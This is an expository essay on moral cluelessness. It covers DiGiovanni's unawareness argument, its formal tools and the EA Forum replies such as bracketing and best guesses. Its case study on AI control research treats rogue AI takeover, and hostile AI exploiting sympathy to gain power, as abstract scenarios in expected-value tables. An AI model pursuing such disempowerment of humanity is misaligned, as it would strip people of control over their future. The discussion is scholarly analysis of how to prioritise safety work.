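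He then proposed that some technical publications are good on some plausible views and harmless on all of them, so people can publish them without worrying about cluelessness. His example was an analysis of what would happen if a cosmic ray changed a single bit in an AI's memory. He accepted that other publications might do harm on some views and wanted researchers to look for ways to remove the danger while keeping the benefit. He thought most technical work was already harmless on all plausible views.

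MichaelStJules agreed that unpublished research is mostly harmless, apart from taking time from other work. He thought published research could do more harm because its readers have other priorities. A paper about s-risks might divert attention from a danger that others consider more urgent, or it might help those people cooperate with people focused on s-risks. He thought deep uncertainty was the right default, and he wanted to know whether almost every reasonable and informed person would accept each trade-off. Learning about errors that reverse an AI's goal had been useful to him, but it had also left him more clueless about nearly every intervention.

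steve2152's claim can be stated with a representor R. A publication is harmless on every plausible view if EV_Pr(publishing) ≥ EV_Pr(not publishing) for every Pr in R, and good on some if the left side is greater for at least one. This is weaker than being robustly good, which requires the left side to be greater every time, but it is still a sound reason to publish. The difficulty is that even a tiny expected loss under a single probability function breaks the condition. An analysis of changed bits might take a reader away from better work, or help a company release a dangerous model sooner by making it more reliable. These possibilities are remote, and anyone who ignores effects that small can reasonably call the paper harmless. Someone who counts every effect, however remote, would need a reason to think that none of them tips the balance under any plausible view, and neither side of the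 debate supplied one.

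## The argument that unawareness leaves no action robustly good

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that nobody has good grounds for thinking any action better than its alternatives when all its effects are counted. He made the case in a series of Effective Altruism Forum posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. If he is right, no action is robustly good, meaning that none has a higher expected value than its alternatives under every reasonable assignment of probabilities. The same goes for doing nothing, saving money and studying the problem further.

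The argument starts from unawareness, which takes two forms. Sometimes people haven't thought of an outcome. An engineer who designed graphics chips for video games in the 1990s probably never considered that such chips would be used to train AI systems. Other times people have thought of an outcome only in outline. "AI takes over the world" covers both a future in which machines kill every living thing and one in which they let humanity live comfortably in a few galaxies.

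Greaves and MacAskill see no special difficulty in unawareness, because overlooking an important distinction can lead someone to the wrong expected value just as lacking an important fact can. DiGiovanni replies that a person who is merely uncertain can still say what she is trading off, but she can't weigh outcomes she is unable to describe. For example, suppose action A saves one life more than B if it rains, B saves two more than A if it stays dry, and rain is three times as likely. She can then calculate that A is better by 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 lives in expectation.

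Missing details don't always matter. A gambler doesn't care exactly where a die lands, only which number is on top. But an impartial altruist cares about the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and a description like "AI takes over the world" leaves nearly all of that unspecified.

### The three premises

In June 2026 DiGiovanni restated the argument as three premises about preferences between any two actions, A and B, on impartial altruistic grounds. Such grounds give weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live.

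1. **Normative premise.** To justify preferring A on these grounds, it is not enough that A follows a sensible rule of thumb. A person must have reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. **Conceptual premise.** If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no basis for expecting her idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. The actions are then incomparable, and she should not force a ranking by choosing an exact number or a best guess.
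3. **Empirical premise.** For any pair of actions, people's understanding of the total consequences is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds.

The normative premise requires only an expectation of an action's value, not knowledge of it. Someone with exactly as much reason to think that her idealised self would value an action at +x as at −x, for every x, should expect its value to be zero. DiGiovanni does not deny that there are reasons for particular actions. Saving a child, for example, is a reason to buy bednets. But he thinks the donor has no basis for thinking that the reasons in favour outweigh the reasons against.

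Mogensen had reached a similar conclusion about particular charities, but he relied on effects people have identified, such as changes in population. DiGiovanni adds effects nobody has identified and extends the conclusion to every action.

A reader asked DiGiovanni if this makes it indeterminate, on impartial grounds, whether donating to improve the lives of farmed shrimp is better than torturing one's own family and friends. He said it does, though other moral rules plainly forbid the torture. He thinks people still have reasons that don't depend on total consequences, such as honesty, compassion and love for particular people. Most people will find his answer hard to accept, so the premises need strong support.

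### Expected value when some outcomes are unknown

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) compares actions by extending expected value to outcomes that people understand coarsely or not at all. He calls the result unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV).

To do the calculation, a person first lists the hypotheses she is aware of, plus a catch-all for every other possibility. She then breaks each hypothesis into more specific versions and gives each version a value. Because her evidence does not determine exactly how likely the versions are, she uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and works out the expected value under each.

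Take the hypothesis that an AI seizes control. In one version it turns everything within reach into paperclips, and in another it leaves humans 1 percent of what it could reach. Suppose these are worth 0 and 10 units. A distribution with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 makes the hypothesis worth 2, and one with the weights reversed makes it worth 8. If all the weights in between are reasonable too, its value is the interval from 2 to 8.

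For a strategy s and a set of distributions P, the full definition is

UEV(s) = {EV_p(s) : p ∈ P}.

DiGiovanni then compares strategies by the same test as maximality. A strategy s can be better than a strategy t even if their intervals overlap. If s is worth 3 whenever t is worth 2, and 9 whenever t is worth 8, then s is better, although its interval runs from 3 to 9 and t's runs from 2 to 8. Two strategies can't be compared when the difference between their values is positive under some distributions and negative under others.

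On DiGiovanni's view, the person's evidence and principles do not determine a single value, so more thought would not uncover a correct figure within the interval. He admits that the ends of the interval are also somewhat arbitrary, but thinks that choosing one number inside it would be more arbitrary. This defence is reasonable when the interval extends far on both sides of zero, but less convincing when moving one end slightly would change whether the action counts as robustly good.

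### Why the interval might be wide

People don't suspend judgment about whether to eat a sandwich, although it could kill them in a way they haven't thought of. DiGiovanni argues that they don't need to, both because they understand sandwiches and bodies well enough to rule out most surprises and because they have a long record of eating safely. He thinks an altruist has neither kind of support for judging an action's total consequences.

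His example of the catch-all problem is a campaign for the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious. Suppose a campaigner realises that hostile AI systems could exploit public sympathy to gain power. She should count this possibility against the campaign, but she must also decide whether discovering it makes other undiscovered harms more likely. That depends on how likely she was to notice this danger if there were many others like it, compared with if there were few, and she has almost no basis for estimating either probability.

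She could try to avoid the catch-all by dividing the future into categories that cover every possibility. But ten yes-or-no questions produce 2^10 = 1,024 categories, and each would still be vague. DiGiovanni describes one in which it is hard to tell which systems are conscious, most people want tight control over AI, and hostile systems cooperate more with those who treat them well. In that category, the campaign might prevent terrible mistreatment and encourage cooperation, or it might weaken controls that people badly need, and we can't tell from the description which effect is larger.

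He also points to considerations that altruists have missed. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a medieval altruist who tries to help the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, because the benefits of science have never occurred to him. More recently, telling people that farm animals are intelligent looked like a good way to reduce suffering, until somebody noticed that consumers might eat a greater number of small animals in place of large ones. Altruists have also kept finding larger groups to care about, from poor people to farmed animals, wild animals and the inhabitants of the far future.

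Discovering that a benefit is smaller than expected can be enough to show that an action is harmful. Suppose a researcher thinks her project is worth 11 units, and it draws a colleague away from a project worth 10, for a net gain of 1. If she then discovers that her project is worth only 9, the net gain becomes a net loss of 1.

This record justifies expecting more surprises, but it doesn't show how large they will be. Nobody has counted the considerations that confirmed an earlier plan, and people probably remember the reversals better. One reader said he hadn't come across a strange new possibility of this kind in several years, so he doubted that many remained. DiGiovanni acknowledges that people disagree about the empirical premise partly because they have different intuitions about how to extrapolate from past discoveries, and that they find these intuitions hard to explain to each other.

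Skilled forecasters provide some evidence against him, because they can predict events such as the length of the war in Ukraine better than chance without tracing every cause. He answers that wars depend on familiar human behaviour, whereas the effects of AI policy may depend on how a new kind of intelligence develops. He adds that forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI still differ by several orders of magnitude after long debate. But they disagree mainly about how large the risk is. If one forecaster thinks a safety project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster and another says 1 in 100,000, both think it helps.

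### Choosing a better outcome and reaching it

DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways an apparently good intervention can go wrong, a distinction he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention has outcome robustness if the change it aims at would make the world better under every reasonable assignment of probabilities. It has implementation robustness if it produces that change without also causing harm that outweighs it.

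Efforts to stop AI systems from taking power from humanity lack outcome robustness if, for all anyone can tell, the people who kept power might spread more suffering through space than the AI systems would. They lack implementation robustness if safety research might make AI companies complacent and a takeover more likely, or if it might speed up a race between countries that ends in a war with new weapons.

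People can easily check one of these and overlook the other. A campaigner who is sure that takeover would be terrible may conclude that work against it is good without asking whether the work succeeds. The disputes about RLHF were mostly about implementation, since nearly everyone involved wanted to avoid losing control of AI. The dispute over s-risks was largely about the outcome, because people disagreed about whether human survival was better than a lifeless universe.

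### The AI safety case study

DiGiovanni applies the framework to AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to. He assumes that its most important effects come through four lasting conditions that the world might soon enter:

- **Rogue:** AI systems that have disempowered humanity settle space according to their own values.
- **Benevolent:** relatively well-meaning humans fix the values that guide the settlement of space.
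- **Malevolent:** relatively ill-meaning humans do so.
- **Other:** anything else happens, including a catastrophe that keeps Earth's inhabitants from ever settling space.

If control work changes the probability of each condition h by Δp(h), and that condition has value v(h), the net effect is

Δp(Rogue) × v(Rogue) + Δp(Benevolent) × v(Benevolent) + Δp(Malevolent) × v(Malevolent) + Δp(Other) × v(Other).

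The four changes must add up to zero, because exactly one of the conditions will occur. DiGiovanni chooses his units so that the value of Rogue runs from 0 to 1, and says he made up the numbers. He argues that nobody has reason to use narrower ranges.

| Condition | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
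| Malevolent | whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

He then calculates the net effect for six combinations, arranged in pairs. Each cell in the table below gives the change in probability in percentage points, followed by the value.

| Case | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0; 0.7 | +1.0; 2.0 | +0.1; −0.2 | +0.9; 0 | +0.0058 |
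| 2 | −2.0; 0.7 | +1.0; 0.2 | +0.1; −0.2 | +0.9; 0 | −0.0122 |
| 3 | −0.5; 0 | +1.0; 0.6 | +0.5; −0.1 | −1.0; 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 4 | +0.5; 0 | +1.0; 0.6 | +0.5; −0.1 | −2.0; 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 5 | −0.2; 0.1 | +0.2; 0.6 | 0; −0.5 | 0; −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| 6 | −0.2; 0.1 | +0.04; 0.6 | 0; −0.5 | +0.16; −0.2 | −0.0003 |

Cases 1 and 2 differ only in the value of a benevolent human future. Control work makes a takeover less likely in both, but only half of the probability it removes from Rogue goes to Benevolent. Most of the rest goes to Other, which here is worth nothing. A benevolent future must therefore be worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as a rogue one, for the work to do any good.

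In cases 3 and 4, a benevolent future is clearly better than a takeover. The work reduces the chance of takeover in case 3 and increases it in case 4. The increase in case 4 shifts probability to a worthless outcome from Other, a fairly good set of possibilities worth 0.5 in both cases.

Control work reduces the probability of a takeover by the same small amount in cases 5 and 6. In case 5 all of that probability goes to Benevolent, but in case 6 four-fifths of it goes to Other, which is now worse than Rogue. A war that destroyed civilisation without any AI takeover might be an example of such an outcome.

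A single researcher could hardly shift any of these probabilities by a whole percentage point, but this doesn't affect the argument. Dividing every change by a million would make the net effects a million times smaller without changing their signs.

DiGiovanni makes a more important simplification in the case study by letting the value of each condition vary independently, so he can combine a fairly high value for Rogue with the lowest value for Benevolent. Some of these combinations may be unreasonable if the same facts, such as the universe having plenty of room for happy lives, make both rogue and human futures valuable. But ruling out case 2 would not make control work robustly good, because the work also does harm in cases 4 and 6, where a benevolent future is better than a rogue one.

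The argument therefore depends mostly on the ranges. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which spending on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, while DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how often such spending could backfire. Case 4 is hard to dismiss because experts still disagree about whether research on RLHF made the world safer. Case 2 has less evidence behind it. It assumes that well-meaning humans might do much worse with the universe than machines that had overthrown them, and the main reason to take this seriously is that nobody can picture either future in detail.

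### A case where the ranking of outcomes is known

DiGiovanni also gives a toy example in which an altruist knows far more than anyone does in reality. She knows that a benevolent future is better than a takeover by uncontrolled AI, and that a takeover is better than a malevolent future. She also knows the exact effect of her intervention, which is to move 10 percentage points of probability from takeover to a benevolent future and 1 point from takeover to a malevolent one.

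Let B, R and M be the values of the benevolent, rogue and malevolent futures. The change in expected value is

0.10 × (B − R) − 0.01 × (R − M).

This is negative when R − M, the gap between takeover and malevolence, is more than ten times B − R, the gap between benevolence and takeover. Suppose B is 10 and R is 0. If M is −50, the intervention gains 1 unit and loses 0.5, so it is worth doing. If M is −200, it still gains 1 but loses 2, so it does harm. An altruist who finds both values of M reasonable can't say whether the intervention is good, even though it is ten times as likely to help as to harm.

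People who work on AI safety often pick a bad event and favour whatever makes it less likely, and this example challenges that approach. People who worry about s-risks, and think that deliberate cruelty could be vastly worse than extinction, will readily accept a very low value for M. But the example only shows that such a reversal is possible. If someone has good reason to believe that the worst human futures are at most five times as far below takeover in value as the best ones are above it, they can call the intervention robustly good.

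### Unknown effects that supposedly cancel or follow a pattern

DiGiovanni thinks all the earlier proposals for choosing under uncertainty fail when the aim is to improve total consequences. The simplest proposal is symmetry. People who have no idea what they have missed might assume that the unknown effects favour each action equally, as Greaves does in the example of the old lady and the dictator.

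His objection is that discovering a new effect upsets the balance, just as drawing a ball from a bag changes the odds for the next draw. If you know that the bag holds five black and five white balls, drawing a black one lowers the chance that the next is black to 4/9. If you instead began by thinking every number of black balls equally likely, it raises the chance to 2/3. In the same way, finding a hidden harm leaves one fewer to discover, but may also be a sign that many remain. There is no reason to expect these two considerations to cancel exactly.

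This is one of his strongest objections because it applies to anyone who has ever discovered an unexpected harm or benefit, even without a long history of reversals. But it leaves open how far the balance shifts, and a small shift would matter only if the action's known benefits were also small. He still needs the claim that the unknown effects are large to get from a broken symmetry to an indeterminate answer.

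Tomasik's idea of extrapolating from known considerations has a related problem. His standard error treats each discovered consideration as a random draw, but DiGiovanni replies that discoveries aren't random. People who like to act may notice reasons for acting, while cautious people may notice dangers. The considerations people think of also depend on their interests, their friends and what they happen to read.

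More discoveries don't remove this kind of bias. In the blood drive example, Andrew's discoveries favoured donating by 1 point on average. Suppose the way he finds considerations could distort that average by up to 3 points in either direction. The corrected average could then be anywhere from −2 to 4, whether he had made five discoveries or 5,000. A defender who replies that the unknown bias is equally likely to go either way is appealing to symmetry again. The objection is convincing for close decisions, but weaker where nearly every known consideration favours the same option, unless the possible bias is very large.

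### Past success and simple arguments

Tomasik recommended strategies that would have worked for an altruist in 1800, such as promoting peace and reflection. DiGiovanni accepts that these probably improved human life over the next two centuries, although he notes that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise and that philosophy also inspired dictators. He thinks the same forces of economics, society and human biology governed people's welfare throughout that period. But the distant future may depend on different things, such as how superintelligent machines settle space or deal with other civilisations.

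He warns that the historical record looks much worse once billions of farmed animals count as well as people, because peace and stability helped make factory farming possible. How good the record looks also depends on the goal used to judge it. Modern philosophy did well by the standard of medium-term human welfare, but a believer who wanted to save immortal souls would call it a disaster.

How much this objection weakens the case for peace and cooperation depends on how likely we think it is that people in 2200 will still have to settle conflicts, correct mistakes and share resources. If they do, the past remains a useful guide. DiGiovanni has shown that peace and cooperation may have different effects in a world run by machines, but has not shown that they probably will.

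Christiano preferred simple arguments because a long chain of reasoning can go wrong in more places. DiGiovanni agrees that any particular indirect effect is less likely than a direct one. But neglecting indirect effects altogether requires showing either that they average out to something small or that their total probability is low.

The number of possible effects grows with each causal step. Suppose every event could lead to three further events, each with a probability of 0.7. An action then has 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 direct effects on average, but (3 × 0.7)^5, or about 41, effects five steps away. If each event could lead to only 1.2 others on average, with the same probability, an action would have 0.84 direct effects and about 0.4 effects five steps away. Simple arguments are therefore safe guides in the second case, but in the first they are safe only if the many distant effects cancel.

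Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the record of missed considerations matters most for this question. People impressed by how often indirect effects have overturned earlier plans will expect many more such effects, while those who think that most effects fade, or that altruists have already found the main ones, can keep trusting simple arguments.

On DiGiovanni's view, Karnofsky's cluster thinking doesn't solve the problem either. It gives more influence to models that are less likely to have left something out, but even the best available model may leave out most of what matters. A person can sensibly prefer that model to the others without having reason to trust it about what remains unknown.

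### Near-term lock-in

Greaves and MacAskill tried to avoid forecasting the distant future by focusing on events that could soon determine its course. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest approaches in theory, and he responds to it with his case study. Both the value of the lasting conditions these events could create and an intervention's effect on those conditions may be indeterminate.

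Forecasting can be hard even over a short period. If AI speeds up technological change enough to settle the future within ten years, those years could contain as many surprises as a century once did. DiGiovanni compares people forecasting this period to altruists in 1900 trying to foresee the year 2000.

He thinks small actions could have enormous lasting effects, but that people can't tell whether they are preventing a bad future or locking in a worse one. This objection is harder to answer than Tarsney's doubts about prediction, because it still applies when an intervention is shown to have a lasting effect. The toy example strengthens the objection further, since even a reliable intervention with a known ranking of outcomes may fail the test.

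### Building capacity, saving money and private research

The remaining proposal was to put future people in a better position to act. DiGiovanni divides the activities that might do this into those that have a large effect on the world and those that have a small one. The first group includes building a movement, spreading values and gaining influence over AI companies or governments.

Supporters expect the future to go better by their own standards if people who share those standards have more power. DiGiovanni replies that power has many parts, such as control of advanced AI, influence over armies, skill in bargaining and protection from disaster, and that gaining one may mean losing another. Helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might give liberal democracy more influence, but it might also make developers careless and lead to an AI takeover.

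Recruiting people can also stop a project from being robustly good. Suppose your project would gain 5 units by itself under every reasonable distribution, but it draws Bob away from a project of his own whose value could lie anywhere from −20 to 20. The total effect then runs from −15 to 25, so your project is no longer robustly good, because Bob's might have been worth more than yours. Since almost every public activity changes what somebody else does, DiGiovanni's test is extremely hard to pass.

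Saving money, making a few careful connections and doing research without publishing much of it look safer, because they change little else and give an altruist more resources or knowledge to use later. DiGiovanni accepts that they could lead to better decisions, but he says they might also do harm. If a donor saves her money, other people might copy her and fail to fund something urgent. A researcher who spends her free time looking for robustly good interventions might become fond of a bad one that she would otherwise never have tried.

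These are his least convincing examples. A donor could save in secret, and people who study a question usually end up knowing more about it. DiGiovanni anticipates that readers will call such worries nitpicks. He thinks such readers give special weight to intended consequences and assume their future selves will act just as they would wish. This caution is fair, but it isn't evidence that the harms are anywhere near as large as the benefits.

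In the earlier example of option value, waiting was worth 5 − 10e units, where e was the probability that later people would judge wrongly. If e could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, waiting is worth between −1 and 2 units, so its sign is indeterminate. But waiting has negative value only if e exceeds 0.5, which means later people would do worse than a coin toss. Someone who thinks that research makes later people at least slightly better than chance can reject that part of the range. DiGiovanni would ask how she knows this, since no one can check such judgments against the total consequences.

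DiGiovanni has a better argument against private research, one that does not rely on side effects. He imagines an altruist who will face an important decision later. If she does no research now, she will choose an action worth anywhere from −20 to 20 units compared with doing nothing. If she does the research, she will find and choose one worth between 1 and 3. The research leads to a robustly good action, but it isn't robustly better than skipping the research, because under some distributions she gives up an action worth 20. Improving her chance of finding robustly good actions is therefore not enough to justify the effort. He calls this picture oversimplified and allows that a principle other than expected value might favour the research.

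### Why wagering on the best-looking option is said to fail

One reply is that if impartial altruism gives no guidance, we lose nothing by acting as though the argument were wrong. This reply assumes that an action is worth exactly zero if the argument is right. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a researcher's intuitions are reliable, in which case her favourite project gains 10 units. If the project were worth exactly zero in the other 90 percent of cases, its expected value would be 0.1 × 10 = 1, and she should go ahead.

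DiGiovanni answers that an indeterminate value is not zero. If the project could be worth anything from −20 to 20 when her intuitions are unreliable, its expected value runs from 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The small chance that her intuitions are reliable raises both ends of the range by only 1, so the range still includes negative and positive values, as with the longer-lasting bednets. In this example, the wager would succeed only if the chance that her intuitions are reliable were above two-thirds.

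The answer holds as long as the harm and benefit under unreliable intuitions are large compared with the benefit under reliable ones. DiGiovanni uses it against each proposal. Weak evidence from history, a slight preference for simple arguments and a modest chance of controlling a lasting event each count in an action's favour, but not enough to outweigh everything else that might be true.

He is less sure about a different wager. Someone who is uncertain about the philosophy might give some weight to the view that rational people must always have exact probabilities. On that view, her project may have an enormous positive expected value, while on DiGiovanni's it has no expected value she can compare with the alternative's. So perhaps she should follow the only theory that tells her what to do. He objects that the two theories measure reasons too differently for anyone to simply say that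 the large number in one outweighs honesty or love in the other. People are also drawn to impartial altruism partly because they dislike arbitrary distinctions, so it would be odd to rescue it with arbitrary probabilities. He calls the question difficult and says he is not too confident in this reply.

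## Replies to the unawareness argument and what each recommends

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited its readers to refute DiGiovanni. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for the best essays and comments, and up to $50,000 more for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive critique. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reported in August that three of the 76 essays submitted had won prizes. Elliott Thornley received $2,500, and Magnus Vinding and a writer using the name Impartial Partially received $1,500 each. The judges withheld the large prize, which remains open, because no essay had changed their minds significantly. The judges were Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself. All three had argued that altruists are often clueless, so their decision is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

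Critics reject different parts of the unawareness argument. Some deny that an altruist has to compare total consequences, and others think she can compare them by her best guess or by degrees. Thornley rejects the first premise and argues that the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true.

### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

The donor choosing between bednets and wishes knows that nets protect children who would otherwise catch malaria, and that a granted wish pleases a sick child. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose "bracketing", which means deciding by such effects and setting aside those she is clueless about. On their theory, she ought to choose bednets even though she can't say that bednets are better overall. They do not mean bracketing as a shortcut to the best total result, so DiGiovanni, a co-author,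 can accept it without retracting his claims about total consequences.

In bottom-up bracketing, the donor asks, for each person, whether one option is better for that person under every probability function in her representor. She sets aside everyone for whom the functions disagree and adds up the gains and losses of the rest. In top-down bracketing, she looks for every group whose combined welfare she can compare and that she could not enlarge without becoming clueless again. She prefers an option if it is better for all of these groups. Both versions favour bednets if the malaria victims and the sick child form the only such group.

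The versions can also give conflicting recommendations. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) discusses a case from Kollin and colleagues with three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cara. Their welfare depends on an uncertain fact, and the chooser's credence in it covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

| Option | If the fact is true | If the fact is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cara 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cara 10 |
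| B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cara 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cara 0 |

Ann is better off under A in both columns. If p is the probability that the fact is true, Ben's expected welfare is 10p under A and 20(1 − p) under B, so A is better for him only if p is above 2/3. By the same reasoning, A is better for Cara only if p is below 1/3. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets Ben and Cara aside and favours A for Ann's sake. Top-down bracketing treats all three as one comparable group and favours B, because together they get 11 units from A and 20 from B whether the fact is true or false.

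Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because they think a consequentialist must choose an option that gives a larger total however the facts turn out. Impartial Partially answers that altruistic reasons come from persons. Ann could object to B, whereas Ben and Cara, knowing only what the chooser knows, could not object to either option. An example with infinitely many people supports considering individuals before adding anything up. If there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative, and everybody gains 100 units, there is still exactly one person at each level, so the overall pattern is unchanged even though every person is better off.

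DiGiovanni said the essay had made him more favourable to the bottom-up version, though he thinks moments in a person's life may be more basic than persons. Mogensen was less convinced, and suggested using the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 units under B. Twiggy gets nothing under A, so A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. A defender could reply that "Twiggy" is only a description, which fits Cara if the fact is true and Ben if it is false. But if the chooser picks A, a real person will be 20 units worse off, against gains of 11 for the other two. It's hard to see why that loss should count for nothing merely because nobody knows who bears it.

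### How to divide up the effects

DiGiovanni had earlier raised a different doubt, about how a donor describes what she knows. She might say that bednets save lives and that she is clueless about everything else. She could also say that bednets slightly raise the risk of extinction, which makes one particular future full of happy people less likely, and that she is clueless about everything else. The first description favours bednets and the second counts against them, so she can get either answer by choosing a description, unless something makes one of them the right one.

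Kollin and colleagues prevent this by fixing the units in advance, but must then say what the units are. Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, compares persons with regions of space and time. Persons plainly matter, but many future people will exist only if the donor makes a particular choice, since small delays change who is conceived. One group could contain the happy people who will exist if she buys nets, and another the happy people who will exist if she doesn't. These groups favour opposite choices, so top-down bracketing gives no answer. Regions avoid this problem because a given place in the far future might contain a happy person either way, so the donor is clueless about that place and sets it aside. But nobody cares about a region for its own sake, and Clifton admits that the choice is between a well-motivated theory that may give no guidance and a poorly motivated one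 that gives the expected answers.

Impartial Partially argues that it is sometimes correct to recommend neither option. For example, an action might save Mel from malaria, which is worth 5 units to her, but have an unknown chance of causing the birth of Alice, whose life would be worth −10. Alice supplies a reason of unknown strength against the action, so either choice is permissible. If nobody can tell whether Alice's life would be happy or wretched, she supplies no reason in either direction, and Mel's interest decides in favor of saving her. DiGiovanni suspects that real donations are more like the first case, because buying bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

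Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Take an example with two people and three options. For the first person, A is better than B by 1 unit and B is better than C by 1 unit, and the chooser sets the second person aside in both comparisons. But when she compares C with A, she can count both people, and C is better by 6 to 8 units. Clifton replies that bracketing is a theory of what to choose, which need not match what is better. To avoid a series of choices around the circle that leaves her worse off, the chooser can first rule out any whole plan that does worse in total, as with the money pumps discussed earlier.

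Clifton hopes that bracketing can justify the attention that effective altruists already give to global health and animal welfare. But a reader pointed out that AI might soon kill the people who receive bednets, so the risk from AI still matters when the far future is set aside. At GiveWell's 2018 estimate of $4,500 per life, $1 million spent on nets saves about 220 children. To save as many lives in expectation, a safety project with the same budget would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people now alive by about 1 in 36 million.

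A project needs to make only that small change, but it has to lower the risk, and according to the answer to the reader, nobody has good grounds for saying that any particular project does. Work on animal welfare might still do more good, according to the same answer, if the far future doesn't count.

Near-term causes also have conflicting effects. The people saved by nets may eat meat, and a campaign against meat spares farmed animals but may increase the number of wild animals that suffer. If a donor can't compare the effects on these two groups of animals, one set of effects supports the campaign and the other counts against it, so bracketing helps her no more than ordinary consequentialism does. Bracketing therefore supports near-term work only where the near-term effects don't conflict in this way.

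### Bracketing between moral views

Few people are pure consequentialists, and many give some weight to several moral theories. A common proposal is to score each action under every theory and average the scores, weighted by one's confidence in each theory. But cluelessness under one theory can leave the average unable to settle whether to act, even when another theory gives a clear answer. Suppose someone is equally confident in impartial consequentialism, which gives an action a score anywhere from −20 to 20, and in common-sense morality, which gives it 4. The average ranges from −8 to 12, so she can't tell whether to act.

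*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies bracketing to normative theories. An agent choosing between two actions finds the largest groups of theories that can jointly compare the actions, and follows their verdict. If impartial consequentialism cannot rank the actions, it gives no reason against choosing either, and the agent may act on the remaining theories. DiGiovanni can therefore condemn torturing one's family while holding that its total consequences are indeterminate.

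Impartial Partially finds a tension between the remark about complaints and DiGiovanni's rule. The remark suggests applying each theory separately and dropping those that give no verdict, which is the bottom-up procedure. The rule is top-down, so a theory that cannot rank two actions by itself may still affect the result when combined with others. The rule also depends on how finely people divide theories, since utilitarianism could count as one view or a dozen. In the title of an essay listed on the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) page, Ameenah claims that any rule for dividing up views would destroy the resulting argument for near-term causes.

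Without such a rule, the recommendation depends on a person's other moral views. Someone who thinks we owe most to people in need whom we can identify will buy bednets. Someone who has promised colleagues to finish a safety project has a reason to finish it. These reasons don't depend on what the world will be like in a million years, but they also don't support the claim that led many people to choose AI safety, that it is the best way to improve the distant future.

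### Acting on a best guess

Many critics think DiGiovanni is wrong to forbid best guesses when people understand the consequences poorly, because everyday decisions have unforeseen consequences too. Vinding argues that it would be absurd for someone to suspend judgment about ordinary precautions against injury because she might be living in a computer simulation or physics might be badly incomplete. DiGiovanni can reply, as he did about sandwiches, that people have a long record of what keeps them safe. Another entrant complained that nobody can say where understanding becomes too coarse to trust. DiGiovanni recognises a version of this problem, but he thinks total consequences are beyond the line wherever it falls. An imprecise line can still have clear cases on both sides, so its imprecision doesn't support either position.

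Michael Dickens defended best guesses in an essay that reached the judges' shortlist. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell also defended them in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), which he wrote too late to enter. Chappell grants that it is often extremely hard to tell what would be best, but he objects to the stronger claim that nobody could form a reasonable expectation however carefully they investigated. He compares that claim to radical scepticism about the external world, which philosophers may reasonably reject even though they can't refute it to the sceptic's satisfaction.

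He also thinks we should be more confident that the conclusion is false than that all the premises are true. A person who is 80 percent confident in each of three independent premises should be only about 51 percent confident that all three are true. She may be much more confident that starting a nuclear war would make the world worse in expectation.

Chappell suggests that DiGiovanni confuses how to arrive at a credence with which credence the evidence supports. There may be a right credence even if nobody has a method for finding it. He also draws on Caspar Hare, whose sealed-envelope puzzle appeared earlier. Hare holds that a prospect can be worth choosing even if a better-informed person would find the results incomparable. On this account, a reason has to favour one option over another. Cluelessness about remote effects doesn't do that, so it leaves the reason to save a child's life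 unchanged.

DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that rationality does not require people to have determinate beliefs, and that doing without them leads to different ways of deciding. A commenter on Chappell's post pressed the point by imagining an opponent, Anti-Richard, whose best guess is that a nuclear war would be good, because the survivors might become more peaceful or because extinction might make room for aliens with better values. The commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell's guess over Anti-Richard's. Chappell answered that there is no neutral procedure for deciding this, and that we have to judge whose claims are more credible, just as we do with somebody who expects the future to be unlike the past.

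The commenter replied that judgments about jumping off cliffs are different because people who got them wrong died, whereas nothing has ever corrected anyone's judgment about all the consequences of a war until the end of time. This seems right about where trustworthy intuitions come from. But it does not show that the two guesses are equally good, because Chappell also offers a general reason for his guess. His "value correlation thesis" holds that actions that look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run.

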